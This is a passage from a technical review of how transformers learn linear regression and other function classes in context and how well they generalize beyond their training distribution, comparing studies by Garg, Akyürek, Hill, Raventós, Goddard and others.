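Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* that a transformer can select among statistical methods. They constructed weights for two procedures. One fits several methods to part of the examples in the prompt, measures their errors on the rest, and predicts with a method that does nearly as well as the best. The other calculates a summary statistic, for example to determine whether the outputs are categories or continuous values, and then applies a suitable method. Both constructions use a simplified form of attention with ReLU in place of softmax.

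Bai and colleagues' main example is linear regression with more than one possible noise level. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, is a good method here. The best penalty is proportional to the noise variance, so it is 25 times as large for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 as for 0.1. They proved that a transformer can predict almost as well as the Bayes-optimal predictor for such a mixture. They also trained an ordinary transformer on these two noise levels. Given 20 examples, it came close to the lowest possible error on both and did better than ridge regression with any single penalty.

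Prediction is guaranteed to be near-optimal only when the test data come from the mixture. Given examples from an unfamiliar function, the hold-out procedure would still return one of the better methods on its list, much like the transformer that Wang and colleagues trained on three classes. It can't produce a method that isn't on the list. Wang and colleagues also point out that the proof doesn't guarantee that training leads to these weights.

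### New labels for a familiar function

Language models can sort sentences into positive and negative even when the examples in the prompt use meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues argue that the models do this by combining a familiar classification with copying, rather than by learning a new task. They built small experiments to separate the classification from the copying.

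The simplest experiment involves only copying. The inputs are five vectors from a long numbered list, and the label for each is the vector s places further down. The shift s stays the same throughout a prompt, so the model can find an earlier occurrence of the final input and copy its label. Wang and colleagues trained three transformers, one on shifts from 50 to 150, one on 50 to 250, and one on 50 to 450. The wider the training range, the better the transformer did on shifts of 500 to 600, whose labels had never appeared in training.

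In a harder version, the label depends on a linear function. The program multiplies wᵀx by 0.4, rounds down, and adds the shift s to get the label's place in the list. A model has to infer w, work out which examples fall in the same band as the final input, and copy their label. The transformers were trained on shifts from 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000, or 100 to 2,000. According to the 2024 version of the paper, only the one trained on the widest range did well on unseen labels.

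Wang and colleagues then replaced the linear function with a quadratic one at test time. The right label was still likely to be in the prompt, but training on a wider range of shifts no longer helped. Their explanation is that the model groups the examples by the function it learned in training, so it copies labels from the wrong examples. It had handled new labels easily in the earlier test because the function behind them was familiar. All the training used linear functions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after training on several kinds of function.

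### Training on some combinations and testing on others

A model that selects among trained classes can handle a new combination if one of those classes consists of combinations. Zhang and colleagues found support for this with sums of waves. Including one kind of sum in the training data was enough for good predictions on most other kinds. They ran the same experiment with products, which were harder. The errors below are for two products absent from all the training data, with 31 to 40 examples in the prompt.

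| Training data | sin(x) times cos(2x) | All four waves multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Single waves only | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| Plus one kind of product | 0.0076 | 0.0099 |
| Plus two kinds | 0.0066 | 0.0090 |
| Plus four kinds | 0.0022 | 0.0070 |
| Random guessing | 0.043 | 0.048 |

The total amount of training data was the same in each case. Adding one kind of product to the training data reduced the error on four multiplied waves from the level of random guessing to about a fifth of that level, and adding three more kinds reduced it only modestly further. Even the transformer trained on four kinds had errors of 0.002 to 0.007 on these two products, compared with less than 0.0001 on most of the products in its training data. So it had learned something general about products but was far from having a complete method for fitting them.

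Zhang and colleagues expected compositions, where one function takes another's output as its input, to be even harder. The inner function changes the distribution of inputs that reach the outer one. The error also fell more slowly in training, so they doubled the training steps to 100,000.

Training on some functions in a class does not always seem to carry over to the others, even when they all use the same simple operation. A parity function, for example, picks out certain bits of its input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) cites experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers trained to learn parity functions in context failed on unseen ones.

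Zhang and colleagues repeated the composition test with a pretrained language model, the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-3. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on number pairs written as text, with functions built from |x| and x². The model failed on compositions when its fine-tuning data contained none, but could fit new ones after fine-tuning on a few forms of composition. The evidence is again mainly plotted curves, but it suggests that ordinary pretraining on text did not teach the model to fit compositions.

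Another experiment used a practical task, calling external software services, with an older model, LLaMA-2. One copy trained only on requests that needed a single service, and the other also trained on requests that needed several. The test requests needed combinations of services that neither copy had trained on. Without examples in the prompt, the first copy's accuracy was 24.1% and the second's was 29.0%. With 16 examples of requests that needed several services, the accuracies rose to 26.3% and 32.0%. Training on combinations helped, but most of the advantage was present without any examples in the prompt, so little of it came from better in-context learning.

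## Linear regression with shifted inputs and weights

Least squares finds the exact weights of any linear function from noise-free examples whose inputs span the input space. A transformer that had learned least squares would therefore keep working if the inputs or weights moved outside the training distribution. Garg and colleagues' model nearly matched least squares on new functions from that distribution, but researchers disagree about whether such models have learned the method itself.

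### The case for least squares

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions and measured how far the transformers' predictions differed from those of standard methods given the same examples. They also worked out which weights a transformer's predictions implied by holding the examples fixed, collecting predictions for many final inputs, and fitting a linear function to them.

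The squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The predictions matched even when there were fewer examples than dimensions, so that many weight vectors fit the examples. Nearest-neighbour averaging, one step of gradient descent, and a single pass of gradient descent through the examples all matched the transformer less closely.

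When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the transformers behaved like ridge regression instead. At every noise level they tried, the ridge penalty that best matched the transformer was the Bayes-optimal one. The closest algorithm also depended on depth: a single step of gradient descent for one-layer models, ridge regression for models with two to four layers, and least squares for models with eight or more.

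They also trained small auxiliary networks to read quantities off the transformer's internal activity. The sum of the example inputs, each multiplied by its output, became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weights around layer 12. A program that computed least squares step by step might produce them in this order. But a quantity can be readable from a network's activity without the network using it for its prediction.

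Transformers can at least implement these methods. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers can update a ridge solution to include one more example, and Bai and colleagues constructed a transformer that computes ridge regression to any precision. But the comparisons of trained models with least squares used prompts from the training distribution. Testing whether training leads a model to use least squares requires prompts from outside that distribution.

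### Altered prompts

Garg and colleagues tested their trained model on several kinds of altered prompts. The table gives its error after 40 noise-free examples, when least squares has zero error in every row.

| Change to the prompt | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| Final input repeats one of the examples | 0.0005 |
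| Example inputs all in one orthant | 0.004 |
| Weights multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016, 0.028 |
| Inputs multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043, 0.58 |

An orthant is a region in which each coordinate has a fixed sign. There are about a million orthants in 20 dimensions, so the final input almost always lay in a different one from the examples. The error rose about sevenfold but stayed small, which rules out any method that relies on finding similar examples.

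In the subspace test, each new input after the tenth example is a combination of earlier ones, so a crude method would count the same information twice. The transformer's error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20, which is close to how least squares behaves. Garg and colleagues had begun training with inputs in a 5-dimensional subspace and gradually added dimensions. A model trained without this warm-up, which might have prepared the transformer for the subspace test, was about as accurate and robust.

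In another test, the final input was perpendicular to all the example inputs, so the examples contained no information about the answer. The model predicted values near zero, as least squares would. When noise was added to the outputs, the model's error peaked near 20 examples, as it does for least squares. Ridge regression would have been better, but the model had trained only on noise-free data.

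The model did less well when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Garg and colleagues made the variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i², so the smallest was 1/400 of the largest. The transformer matched least squares for the first 10 examples, and then its error levelled off. Larger models were generally more accurate on altered prompts, even where they were little better than smaller models on ordinary ones.

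Changing the scale of the inputs caused the largest errors. Tripling the inputs has the same effect on the outputs as tripling the weights, because wᵀ(3x) = (3w)ᵀx. Yet the transformer's error was about 20 times as large when the inputs were tripled as when the weights were.

Gradient descent shows the same asymmetry. Starting from zero weights, one step with step size η predicts

η · Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx)

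for a final input x. If the weights triple, so do the yᵢ and the prediction, which is correct. If the inputs triple, then yᵢ, xᵢ and x all triple, and the prediction grows 27-fold while the true value only triples. Least squares avoids this by dividing by a term that grows with the square of the inputs. The transformer must make most of this correction too, since its errors were far smaller than a prediction nine times too large would give, but its correction gets worse away from the scale it trained on.

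Poor results on rescaled inputs are therefore evidence against a transformer having learned least squares, but not against it having learned gradient descent with a fixed step size. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) compared trained transformers with gradient descent tuned on the training data, varying the range of the inputs and the size of the weights over 10,000 tasks. The two behaved very similarly even outside the training distribution, although the match weakened in deeper models. Consistent with this, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that a simplified transformer with linear attention still works under several kinds of shift, but not when the distribution of the inputs changes.

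### Inputs centred away from zero

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, shifted the mean of the inputs instead of rescaling them. They trained transformers with 12 and 16 layers on linear functions in 10 dimensions, with inputs from a standard normal distribution. At test time, every input coordinate had a mean of either 2, which they call a mild shift, or 4, a severe one.

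Even the mild shift is large, raising the average squared length of an input from 10 to 50. A training input has only about a 3 in 10 million chance of being that long. The severe shift raises the average to 170, and the chance of a training input being that long is about 3 in 10³¹. Both shifts also make the mean square of the inputs unequal across directions. Under the mild shift, it is 41 along the direction of the shift and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Both shifts therefore combine larger inputs with unequal directions, the two changes that Garg and colleagues' model had handled worst.

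For comparison, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained a simpler architecture on the same data. One small network processes each example separately, a second estimates the weights from the average of the results, and a third uses this estimate and the final input to make a prediction. Averaging makes the order of the examples irrelevant, as it is in least squares, whereas a transformer has to learn to ignore the order.

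The simpler architecture learned to fit linear functions but was less accurate than the transformers, even on the training distribution. Under the mild shift, the transformers got worse gradually, while the simpler architecture became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither architecture could learn from the examples. This held with and without noise. A model's rank on the training distribution did not predict its rank under a shift.

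The transformer doesn't have an advantage under every shift. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) also compared transformers with a network that ignores the order of the examples. Both were close to least squares with up to 50 examples. With 100, the transformer was slightly worse, while the other network still matched least squares.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also prove that the model with the lowest possible training error is equivalent to least squares or ridge regression on almost every prompt the training distribution can produce. A normal distribution gives every region some probability, so the theorem formally covers the shifted prompts. But a trained network only approximates this ideal model, and mistakes on prompts with near-zero probability add almost nothing to the training error. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out that performance outside the distribution's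 range depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function.

### Training on half of the dimensions

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) left some directions out of the training inputs. They used the same 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues, in 20 dimensions with up to 40 examples. They split the input space at random into two perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces and trained one transformer only on inputs from the first. The regression weights could point in any direction.

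This transformer did well on new prompts with inputs from the training subspace. Its error was much higher on prompts with inputs from the perpendicular subspace, and it also failed when the inputs came from the full space. Least squares is exact after 10 examples in either subspace and after 20 in the full space. Hill and colleagues then gradually changed the inputs from one subspace to the other, and the transformer's error rose steadily.

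They repeated the experiment, restricting the weights instead of the inputs. The training inputs now covered all 20 dimensions, but every weight vector lay in the first subspace. At test, the weights lay in the perpendicular subspace, and the results were almost the same as before. They also trained models on weights from 5- and 15-dimensional subspaces. All did poorly on weights from the full space, even the one trained on 15 of the 20 dimensions.

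These results rule out more methods than the scaling tests do. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero, even with a fixed step size, treat all directions alike, so rotating the inputs and weights together leaves their predictions unchanged. Since a rotation can turn one 10-dimensional subspace into the other, any of these methods would have the same average error in both. The transformers that Hill and colleagues trained on a single subspace had learned something that depends on direction.

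Hill and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that transformers do not emulate least squares even on the training distribution. With more than 20 examples, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. But least squares is exact on noise-free data, so any approximation looks very bad by comparison. Their own ridge regression also had an error several orders of magnitude larger than least squares. The gap shows that the transformer's precision is limited, which could come from an inexact version of least squares as easily as from a different method.

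Garg and colleagues had found that their model still performed well when the inputs were restricted to a 10-dimensional subspace. Hill and colleagues suggest that it passed this out-of-distribution test because the shift was between the examples and the final input. That can't be the whole explanation, because the subspace test changed all the inputs. A more likely reason is that the model had trained on inputs in every direction, so the test used only part of the space it had trained on.

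### Methods that agree in training and differ elsewhere

A two-dimensional example shows why a transformer's predictions on the training distribution aren't enough to identify its method. Suppose the inputs (x₁, x₂) cover the whole plane, but every training weight vector lies along the first axis. The training functions are then y = ax₁, with a different a in each prompt, and x₂ never affects y.

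The table gives the predictions of four methods for a final input of (1, 3), after two examples with inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1). It shows the training function y = 2x₁ first, then y = x₂, whose weights lie along the other axis.

| Method | y = 2x₁ | y = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 3 |
| Least squares on x₁ alone | 2 | 0.8 |
| Divide y by x₁ in the first example, multiply by the new x₁ | 2 | 2 |
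| The same with the last example | 2 | 0.5 |
| **True value** | **2** | **3** |

Given two noise-free examples, all four methods predict every training function exactly, so no number of training prompts of this length would distinguish them. On y = x₂, they give four different answers, and only ordinary least squares is right.

Training on shorter prompts would favour the wrong methods. Given only the first example, (1, 2) with y = 2, least squares gives the shortest weight vector that fits, (0.4, 0.8), and predicts 2.8 for the final input. The other methods that apply to one example predict the correct value, 2. A transformer trained on prompts of every length would therefore have a lower training error if it ignored x₂.

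In the experiment with restricted weights, the best method for the training data is least squares within the 10-dimensional subspace, which needs only 10 examples instead of 20. Hill and colleagues found that the transformer's error levelled off after about as many examples as the training subspace had dimensions, whether that was 5, 10 or 15. So the transformers had learned to exploit the restriction. When the weights lie in the perpendicular subspace, least squares within the training subspace fits 10 coefficients to what is effectively noise. With 40 examples, its average error would be about 1.3 times that of always answering zero. We should therefore expect a model that learned its training distribution well to fail on these weights.

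In the two-dimensional version of the experiment with restricted inputs, all training inputs have the form (x₁, 0) and the weights can be anything. Because x₂ is always zero, least squares and a method that ignores x₂ make identical predictions at every prompt length, so they have the same training error. They differ on inputs outside the training distribution. Given the example (0, 1) with y = 3, least squares can predict y for other points on the second axis, while the method that ignores x₂ predicts zero for all of them. Which method a transformer learns depends on its architecture and training procedure, so its failure on the perpendicular inputs is evidence about transformers.

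Hill and colleagues tested whether the transformer was ignoring the unfamiliar directions. They removed the part of the test inputs outside the training subspace and ran least squares on what remained, but the error differed from the transformer's. The transformer must therefore use another method, which they do not identify.

The full-space model needs separate evidence, because a network trained on one subspace may have learned something different. Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression barely changed, but the error of a transformer trained on a single scale grew rapidly. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) similarly reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on 5-dimensional problems did badly when the distribution of the outputs changed, even though the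 inputs kept the properties that determine how fast gradient descent converges.

Transformers and least squares also respond differently to deliberately misleading prompts. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) altered the inputs of examples in the prompt to push a prediction towards a chosen wrong value. When the alterations were designed for transformers, least squares made quite different predictions from the transformers, and the difference grew as the chosen value became less typical of the training data. Alterations designed for least squares had similar effects on some of the transformers but not on others.

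Even a very small network can combine methods. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trained a tiny transformer to output the least-squares estimate itself. In some runs, the network relied mainly on a mechanism the researchers had worked out by hand, but also used another they could not explain. They did not test final inputs from outside the training distribution.

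### A signature of familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues also found a difference inside the network between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Just before the output, the transformer represents each input in the prompt as a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers stacked these vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix's size each accounts for.

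For prompts from the training subspace, two directions dominated, and they were nearly the same in every prompt. Hill and colleagues call these two directions a spectral signature. For unfamiliar prompts, the size was spread over more directions, and the leading ones varied from prompt to prompt.

To use this as a detector, they took the two standard directions from a batch of familiar prompts and measured how closely each new prompt's leading directions matched them. They drew a boundary intended to contain 95% of familiar prompts. For the transformer trained on one subspace, 94% of new familiar prompts fell inside the boundary, compared with 19% of prompts from the perpendicular subspace. For a transformer trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%. The low figure for perpendicular prompts is therefore due to the first transformer's training, not to the prompts themselves.

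The output depends heavily on these directions. The transformer computes its prediction by multiplying the final vector by fixed output weights. In familiar prompts, the two leading directions accounted for about 90% of the squared length of those weights, and the next eight for less than 1%. In unfamiliar prompts, the shares were 35% and 39%, respectively.

When Hill and colleagues pooled prompts from both subspaces, prompts that matched the signature more closely tended to have lower error. But familiar prompts have both a strong signature and a low error, so this correlation would appear even if the signature could not distinguish easy from hard prompts within either group. Used as a warning system, the detector would miss about one in five unfamiliar prompts. Hill and colleagues say they have not established how the signature arises in training.

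### Whether broader training would help

Hill and colleagues extended some training runs on the same data from 500,000 steps to 1.5 million and saw no appreciable change. Adding noise to the training outputs did not help with the perpendicular subspace either. A full-space transformer trained with noise behaved like ridge regression even on noise-free prompts, where the transformer trained without noise did better.

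More varied training data did help with rescaled inputs. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, with the factor chosen at random for each batch of prompts. At scales outside the training set, its error grew much less than the single-scale model's. So at least part of the failure on rescaled inputs came from narrow training data, not from a fixed limit of the architecture.

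The experiments did not include an equivalent test for direction. The full-space transformer handled both subspaces, but its training data had covered both. Each restricted transformer trained on one fixed subspace, with no data from the remaining directions. Training data could instead include a little of every direction, for example weight vectors from a limited region around one point. These experiments do not show how large that region must be before a transformer can fit weights outside it.

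## How much of the task space training must cover

Hill and colleagues' restricted transformers failed on directions that their training data left out completely. Researchers have also tested milder gaps, training transformers on either a limited number of weight vectors scattered in all directions or unlimited weight vectors from a single region. In both cases, the transformers began to handle unfamiliar weight vectors once the training data passed a threshold short of full coverage.

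### A fixed list of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed list of M linear functions in 8 dimensions, whose weight vectors they drew from a standard normal distribution before training. Every training sequence used a random function from this list, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. At test, they drew new weight vectors from the same distribution and used prompts with up to 16 examples.

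The best predictor for the training data makes use of the list. It averages the M vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ qᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with qᵢ proportional to e^(−Eᵢ ⁄ 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of vector i on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the noise variance. This predictor extends the first section's toy predictor for slopes 1 and 2 to M vectors. For new weight vectors drawn from the normal distribution, the best method is ridge regression with penalty σ².

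With up to about 64 weight vectors on the list, an 8-layer transformer closely matched the list-based predictor, doing well on the listed functions and badly on new ones. With longer lists, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new functions than the list-based predictor. With 32,768 vectors, it was about as accurate as ridge regression, even on weight vectors midway between two on the list.

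This change was gradual, but Raventós and colleagues found a sharper one when they doubled and then quadrupled the number of training sequences without changing the list. With lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) vectors, the additional training tied the transformer's predictions more closely to the list. With 2¹⁵ or more, it moved the predictions towards ridge regression instead.

Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller, 4-layer model four times as long to test whether transformers above the threshold just needed more time to memorize the list. The smaller model's threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors. With much shorter lists, the model first approached ridge regression and then drifted back towards the list-based predictor. Above the threshold, it approached ridge regression throughout training.

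"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title is relative to the distribution the transformer trained on. Above the threshold, the transformer's predictions still match those of a Bayesian predictor, but one whose prior is the normal distribution that produced the list. The transformer has a higher training error than the list-based predictor and does better on new functions because of it.

Rough memory of the listed vectors isn't enough to explain the transformer's performance on new functions. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each vector in the list-based predictor with a normal distribution centered on it, using the width that worked best on new functions. The transformer still did better than this predictor.

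The threshold rose from about 2¹⁴ vectors in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the number of vectors needed to fill the space densely grows exponentially. With about a million vectors, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the list-based predictor moved further from ridge regression as the number of dimensions increased.

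Weight decay, a training penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate. Making the 4-layer model wider or deeper raised its threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorize more. Making the 8-layer model wider had no effect.

The later paper *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the same kind of threshold persists when the training tasks are spread unevenly across directions, and that it does not depend on the test distribution.

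### Temporary and lasting generalization

A transformer can learn to handle new tasks and then lose the ability with further training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* using Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed list of chains, each with 10 states and its own transition probabilities.

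A transformer can predict such sequences by working out which chain on the list produced them, or by counting how often each state has followed the current one in the prompt. Counting needs longer prompts but works for any chain. Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower one, the transformer memorized the list. Between the two, it learned to count transitions but later switched to memorization. Above the upper one, it appeared to keep counting indefinitely.

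They attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits. Above this threshold, the counting circuit takes the same amount of training to form regardless of the number of chains. They attribute the upper threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

The 4-layer model of Raventós and colleagues also came close to ridge regression for a while when its list of training tasks was short. Their threshold therefore seems to correspond to the upper threshold for Markov chains, above which good performance on new tasks lasts. Garg and colleagues' run with 10,000 weight vectors may also be less conclusive, since more training might have made that transformer depend on its list.

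In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) give less weight to the network's capacity. In their experiments, three common tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10%. As the number of rare tasks increased, transformers switched from recognizing training tasks to learning new ones, including in linear regression.

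Adding rare tasks also leaves less data for each one. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. Wider networks and longer training only delayed the switch. They conclude that limited data per task causes it, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold set mainly by storage capacity. The experiments behind the two explanations used different networks and task mixtures, so they don't settle the disagreement.

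Yan and colleagues also found that one transformer can use both methods. In the linear regression model, they identified directions in the internal activity associated with the three common tasks. Removing these directions erased 84% of the improvement from examples on common tasks and had almost no effect on new ones. Removing a separate set of directions, chosen using rare tasks, erased 85% of the improvement on new tasks and 3% on common ones.

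### Training on part of a sphere

Wang and colleagues object that Raventós and colleagues tested only a small shift. The training and test vectors came from the same normal distribution, so the training data left gaps between vectors but did not leave out a whole region.

Goddard and colleagues left part of the task space out of training. Every weight vector in their main experiment has length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in 10 dimensions. For each training sequence, they drew a new vector from a cap around a fixed point on the sphere. The cap's half-angle is the angle between its centre and its edge. If the centre were the Earth's North Pole, a half-angle of 90° would cover the northern hemisphere, and 120° would reach 30° south.

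They trained 12 transformers with 10 layers each, one for each cap half-angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. The test prompts had 50 noise-free examples, with weight vectors from narrow bands at different distances from the cap's centre. The furthest band lay between 175° and 180°, around the opposite pole.

Transformers trained on vectors from a cap with a half-angle below about 120° did well on new vectors inside the cap, but their error rose outside it. Above about 120°, they did similarly well everywhere on the sphere. This threshold is approximate because the half-angles tested were 15° apart. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the outputs raised it to about 135°.

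Goddard and colleagues identified the switch by dividing the standard deviation of each transformer's errors across the test bands by the mean error. This ratio should be low for a method that treats all directions alike, and it dropped sharply at the switch. A second set of runs, with different starting weights and training vectors, gave consistent results.

These angles leave out less of the sphere than one might expect, because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator. A cap that extends well past the equator therefore covers nearly all of the surface.

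| Half-angle | Surface covered in 3 dimensions | Surface covered in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 63% | 78% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99% |

Measured by surface area, the main experiment therefore required nearly complete coverage. But when Goddard and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, the switch stayed near 120°, even in 3 dimensions, where a quarter of the sphere lies outside the cap. The angle seems to matter more than the share of the surface covered. Transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers also switched at about the same angle.

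### Why the best predictor for the cap would fail outside it

Goddard and colleagues argue that a Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap can't generalize to the rest of the sphere, because it averages only over vectors in the cap. With many examples, its estimate would be roughly the vector in the cap closest to the true one.

Suppose the cap has a half-angle of 120° and the true vector lies 175° from its centre. The nearest vector in the cap is 55° away, so its expected squared error is 2 − 2cos(55°), or about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Averaging several vectors in the cap could reduce the error, but not below about 0.25. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more already did better than this kind of predictor on the opposite side of the sphere, and those past the switch had low errors there.

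Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers generalize because they fail to match the Bayes-optimal predictor. The argument is clearest with noisy outputs, because the Bayesian formula then gives a definite prediction for every prompt, and the transformers still generalized when the half-angle was large enough. Without noise, 10 or more examples generated by a weight vector outside the cap contradict every weight vector inside it, so the formula divides zero by zero and doesn't determine a prediction. Least squares is also exact inside the cap at these prompt lengths, so a transformer could minimize its training error on long prompts and still predict correctly across the whole sphere.

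Knowing the cap gives a clear advantage on short prompts. In a cap with a half-angle of 15°, a predictor that ignored the examples and always used the vector at the centre would have an error of at most 0.07. Least squares has an average error of 0.1 even after 9 noise-free examples, because one of the 10 dimensions is still undetermined. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on small caps beat least squares on short prompts from their own caps. On long prompts, the 15° model was worse than least squares. The models trained on large caps performed similarly to least squares at all lengths, but never quite reached zero error.

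The benefit of specializing shrinks as the cap grows. In 10 dimensions, knowing the cap lowers the expected error before the first example by 0.58 for a half-angle of 45°, 0.07 for 90°, and 0.001 for 120°. Near the switch, specializing would therefore barely reduce training error. But in 3 dimensions the switch happens at about the same angle, even though the benefit at 120° is still 0.06, so the shrinking benefit can't fully explain the switch.

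Early in training, a transformer trained on a small cap with a half-angle of 45° performed much like one that received only the part of each input along the cap's central direction. It later learned to use the other directions. Using only the central direction is a reasonable approximation inside a small cap, where all the weight vectors point in similar directions.

### Number of tasks and spread of tasks

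Goddard and colleagues also varied the size of the cap and the number of training vectors together. They trained 4 transformers for each combination of 12 half-angles and 10 vector counts, which ranged from 4 to 2,048, for a total of 480 transformers. They then measured the error near the cap's centre and on the opposite side of the sphere.

| Training vectors | Inside the cap | Opposite side of the sphere |
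|---|---|---|
| Too few | High error | High error |
| Many, from a small cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a large cap | Low error | Low error |

The boundaries depend on both the cap's size and the number of training vectors. On the opposite side of the sphere, a larger cap partly compensated for having fewer vectors, and vice versa. A large cap didn't help when there were too few vectors, because they were too sparse for the transformer to learn a general method even within the cap. With a small cap, even 2,048 vectors were not enough for low error on the opposite side.

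An error counted as "low" if it was at most 1% of a maximum error. Inside the cap, this maximum depended on the cap's size, because even a poor guess is close to the truth when the cap is small. On the opposite side, the maximum was 4, the expected squared error when the estimated vector points exactly the wrong way. An error there of up to 0.04, which is 4% of the error from always answering zero, therefore counted as good generalization.

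Some of these transformers succeeded with far fewer vectors than the 16,384 or more in Raventós and colleagues' main experiment, but the two results measure different things. Goddard and colleagues applied a fixed error limit after 58,000 training steps, while Raventós and colleagues looked for the number of vectors at which further training no longer makes a transformer depend on its list. Some transformers that met the error limit might have exceeded it after longer training.

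### Classification, small networks and other lengths

The switch from specialist to generalist also appeared at about 135° in a simple classification task, where the label depends only on the sign of wᵀx.

For nonlinear functions, Goddard and colleagues used small ReLU networks with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units and 12 weights. When they drew all the weights together from a cap on a single sphere, the switch came at about 60°. This cap covers about 4% of the sphere, but many sets of weights give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight vector but not the output, so a vector outside the cap can represent the same function as one inside it. When they drew each layer's weights from a separate sphere, the switch moved to about 135°.

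The single-sphere results are also harder to interpret because functions in different parts of the sphere are not equally hard. Near the poles, the output weights are small, which makes the functions more alike. The error therefore did not rise steadily with distance from the cap's centre, and it varied slightly between test bands even past the switch.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the length of the weight vectors. They trained transformers on vectors of length 1 and tested them on caps with the same half-angle but a different radius. When the half-angle was about 45° or more, the transformers handled shorter vectors. The authors do not discuss performance at radii above 1, so this experiment doesn't show that the transformers can handle weights of any length.

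Shorter vectors also make the test easier in one respect, because they produce smaller outputs. At half the training length, always answering zero gives a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1. Garg and colleagues' transformer performed fairly well with weights two or three times their usual size, but it was trained on vectors of varying lengths.

In a further experiment, the inputs came from a cap and the weight vectors from the whole sphere. A less clear switch appeared at about 105°. Goddard and colleagues suggest that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers may have failed on shifted inputs because their training inputs were not varied enough. The cap experiment supports this only indirectly, because it changes only the inputs' direction, while Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's shifts also made the inputs much longer.

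### More tasks from the wrong class

Covering one function class more fully does not seem to help with other classes. Wang and colleagues' transformers did no better on quadratic functions or ReLU networks after training on a million linear functions. That number is well above the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found in 16 and 32 dimensions. The two findings are compatible, although Wang and colleagues present theirs as a refutation, because training on more linear functions can teach a transformer to fit any linear function without teaching it to fit nonlinear ones.

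Goddard and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failures that Yadlowsky and colleagues found with mixtures of function classes. In the cap experiment, only the weight vectors change, and the relationship between the examples and the correct answer stays the same. Goddard and colleagues argue that a line plus a sinusoid changes that relationship, which they call a concept shift, and that training on varied tasks does not necessarily prepare a transformer for this.

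The distinction depends partly on how we describe the problem, since a single procedure could fit lines, sinusoids and their sums, and all three could then count as one class. The practical difference is whether a method that suits the training tasks also works outside them. Least squares works on a large cap of the sphere and on the rest of it. Choosing between a line and a sinusoid works for every function in the 2023 mixture but fails on sums of the two.

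Goddard and colleagues explain Hill and colleagues' failures on perpendicular weight vectors differently. The inner product is the natural measure of similarity between linear tasks, and it is zero for perpendicular vectors. This can't be the full explanation, because Goddard and colleagues' transformers handled vectors perpendicular to the cap's centre and even opposite to it. A more important difference may be that even a small cap spans all 10 dimensions, whereas Hill and colleagues' training subspace left out half of them. Kwon and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer generalizes only within the space spanned by its training vectors. Spanning the whole space was not enough in the cap experiment, since transformers trained on small caps still failed elsewhere on the sphere.

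## Mathematical accounts of when generalization is possible

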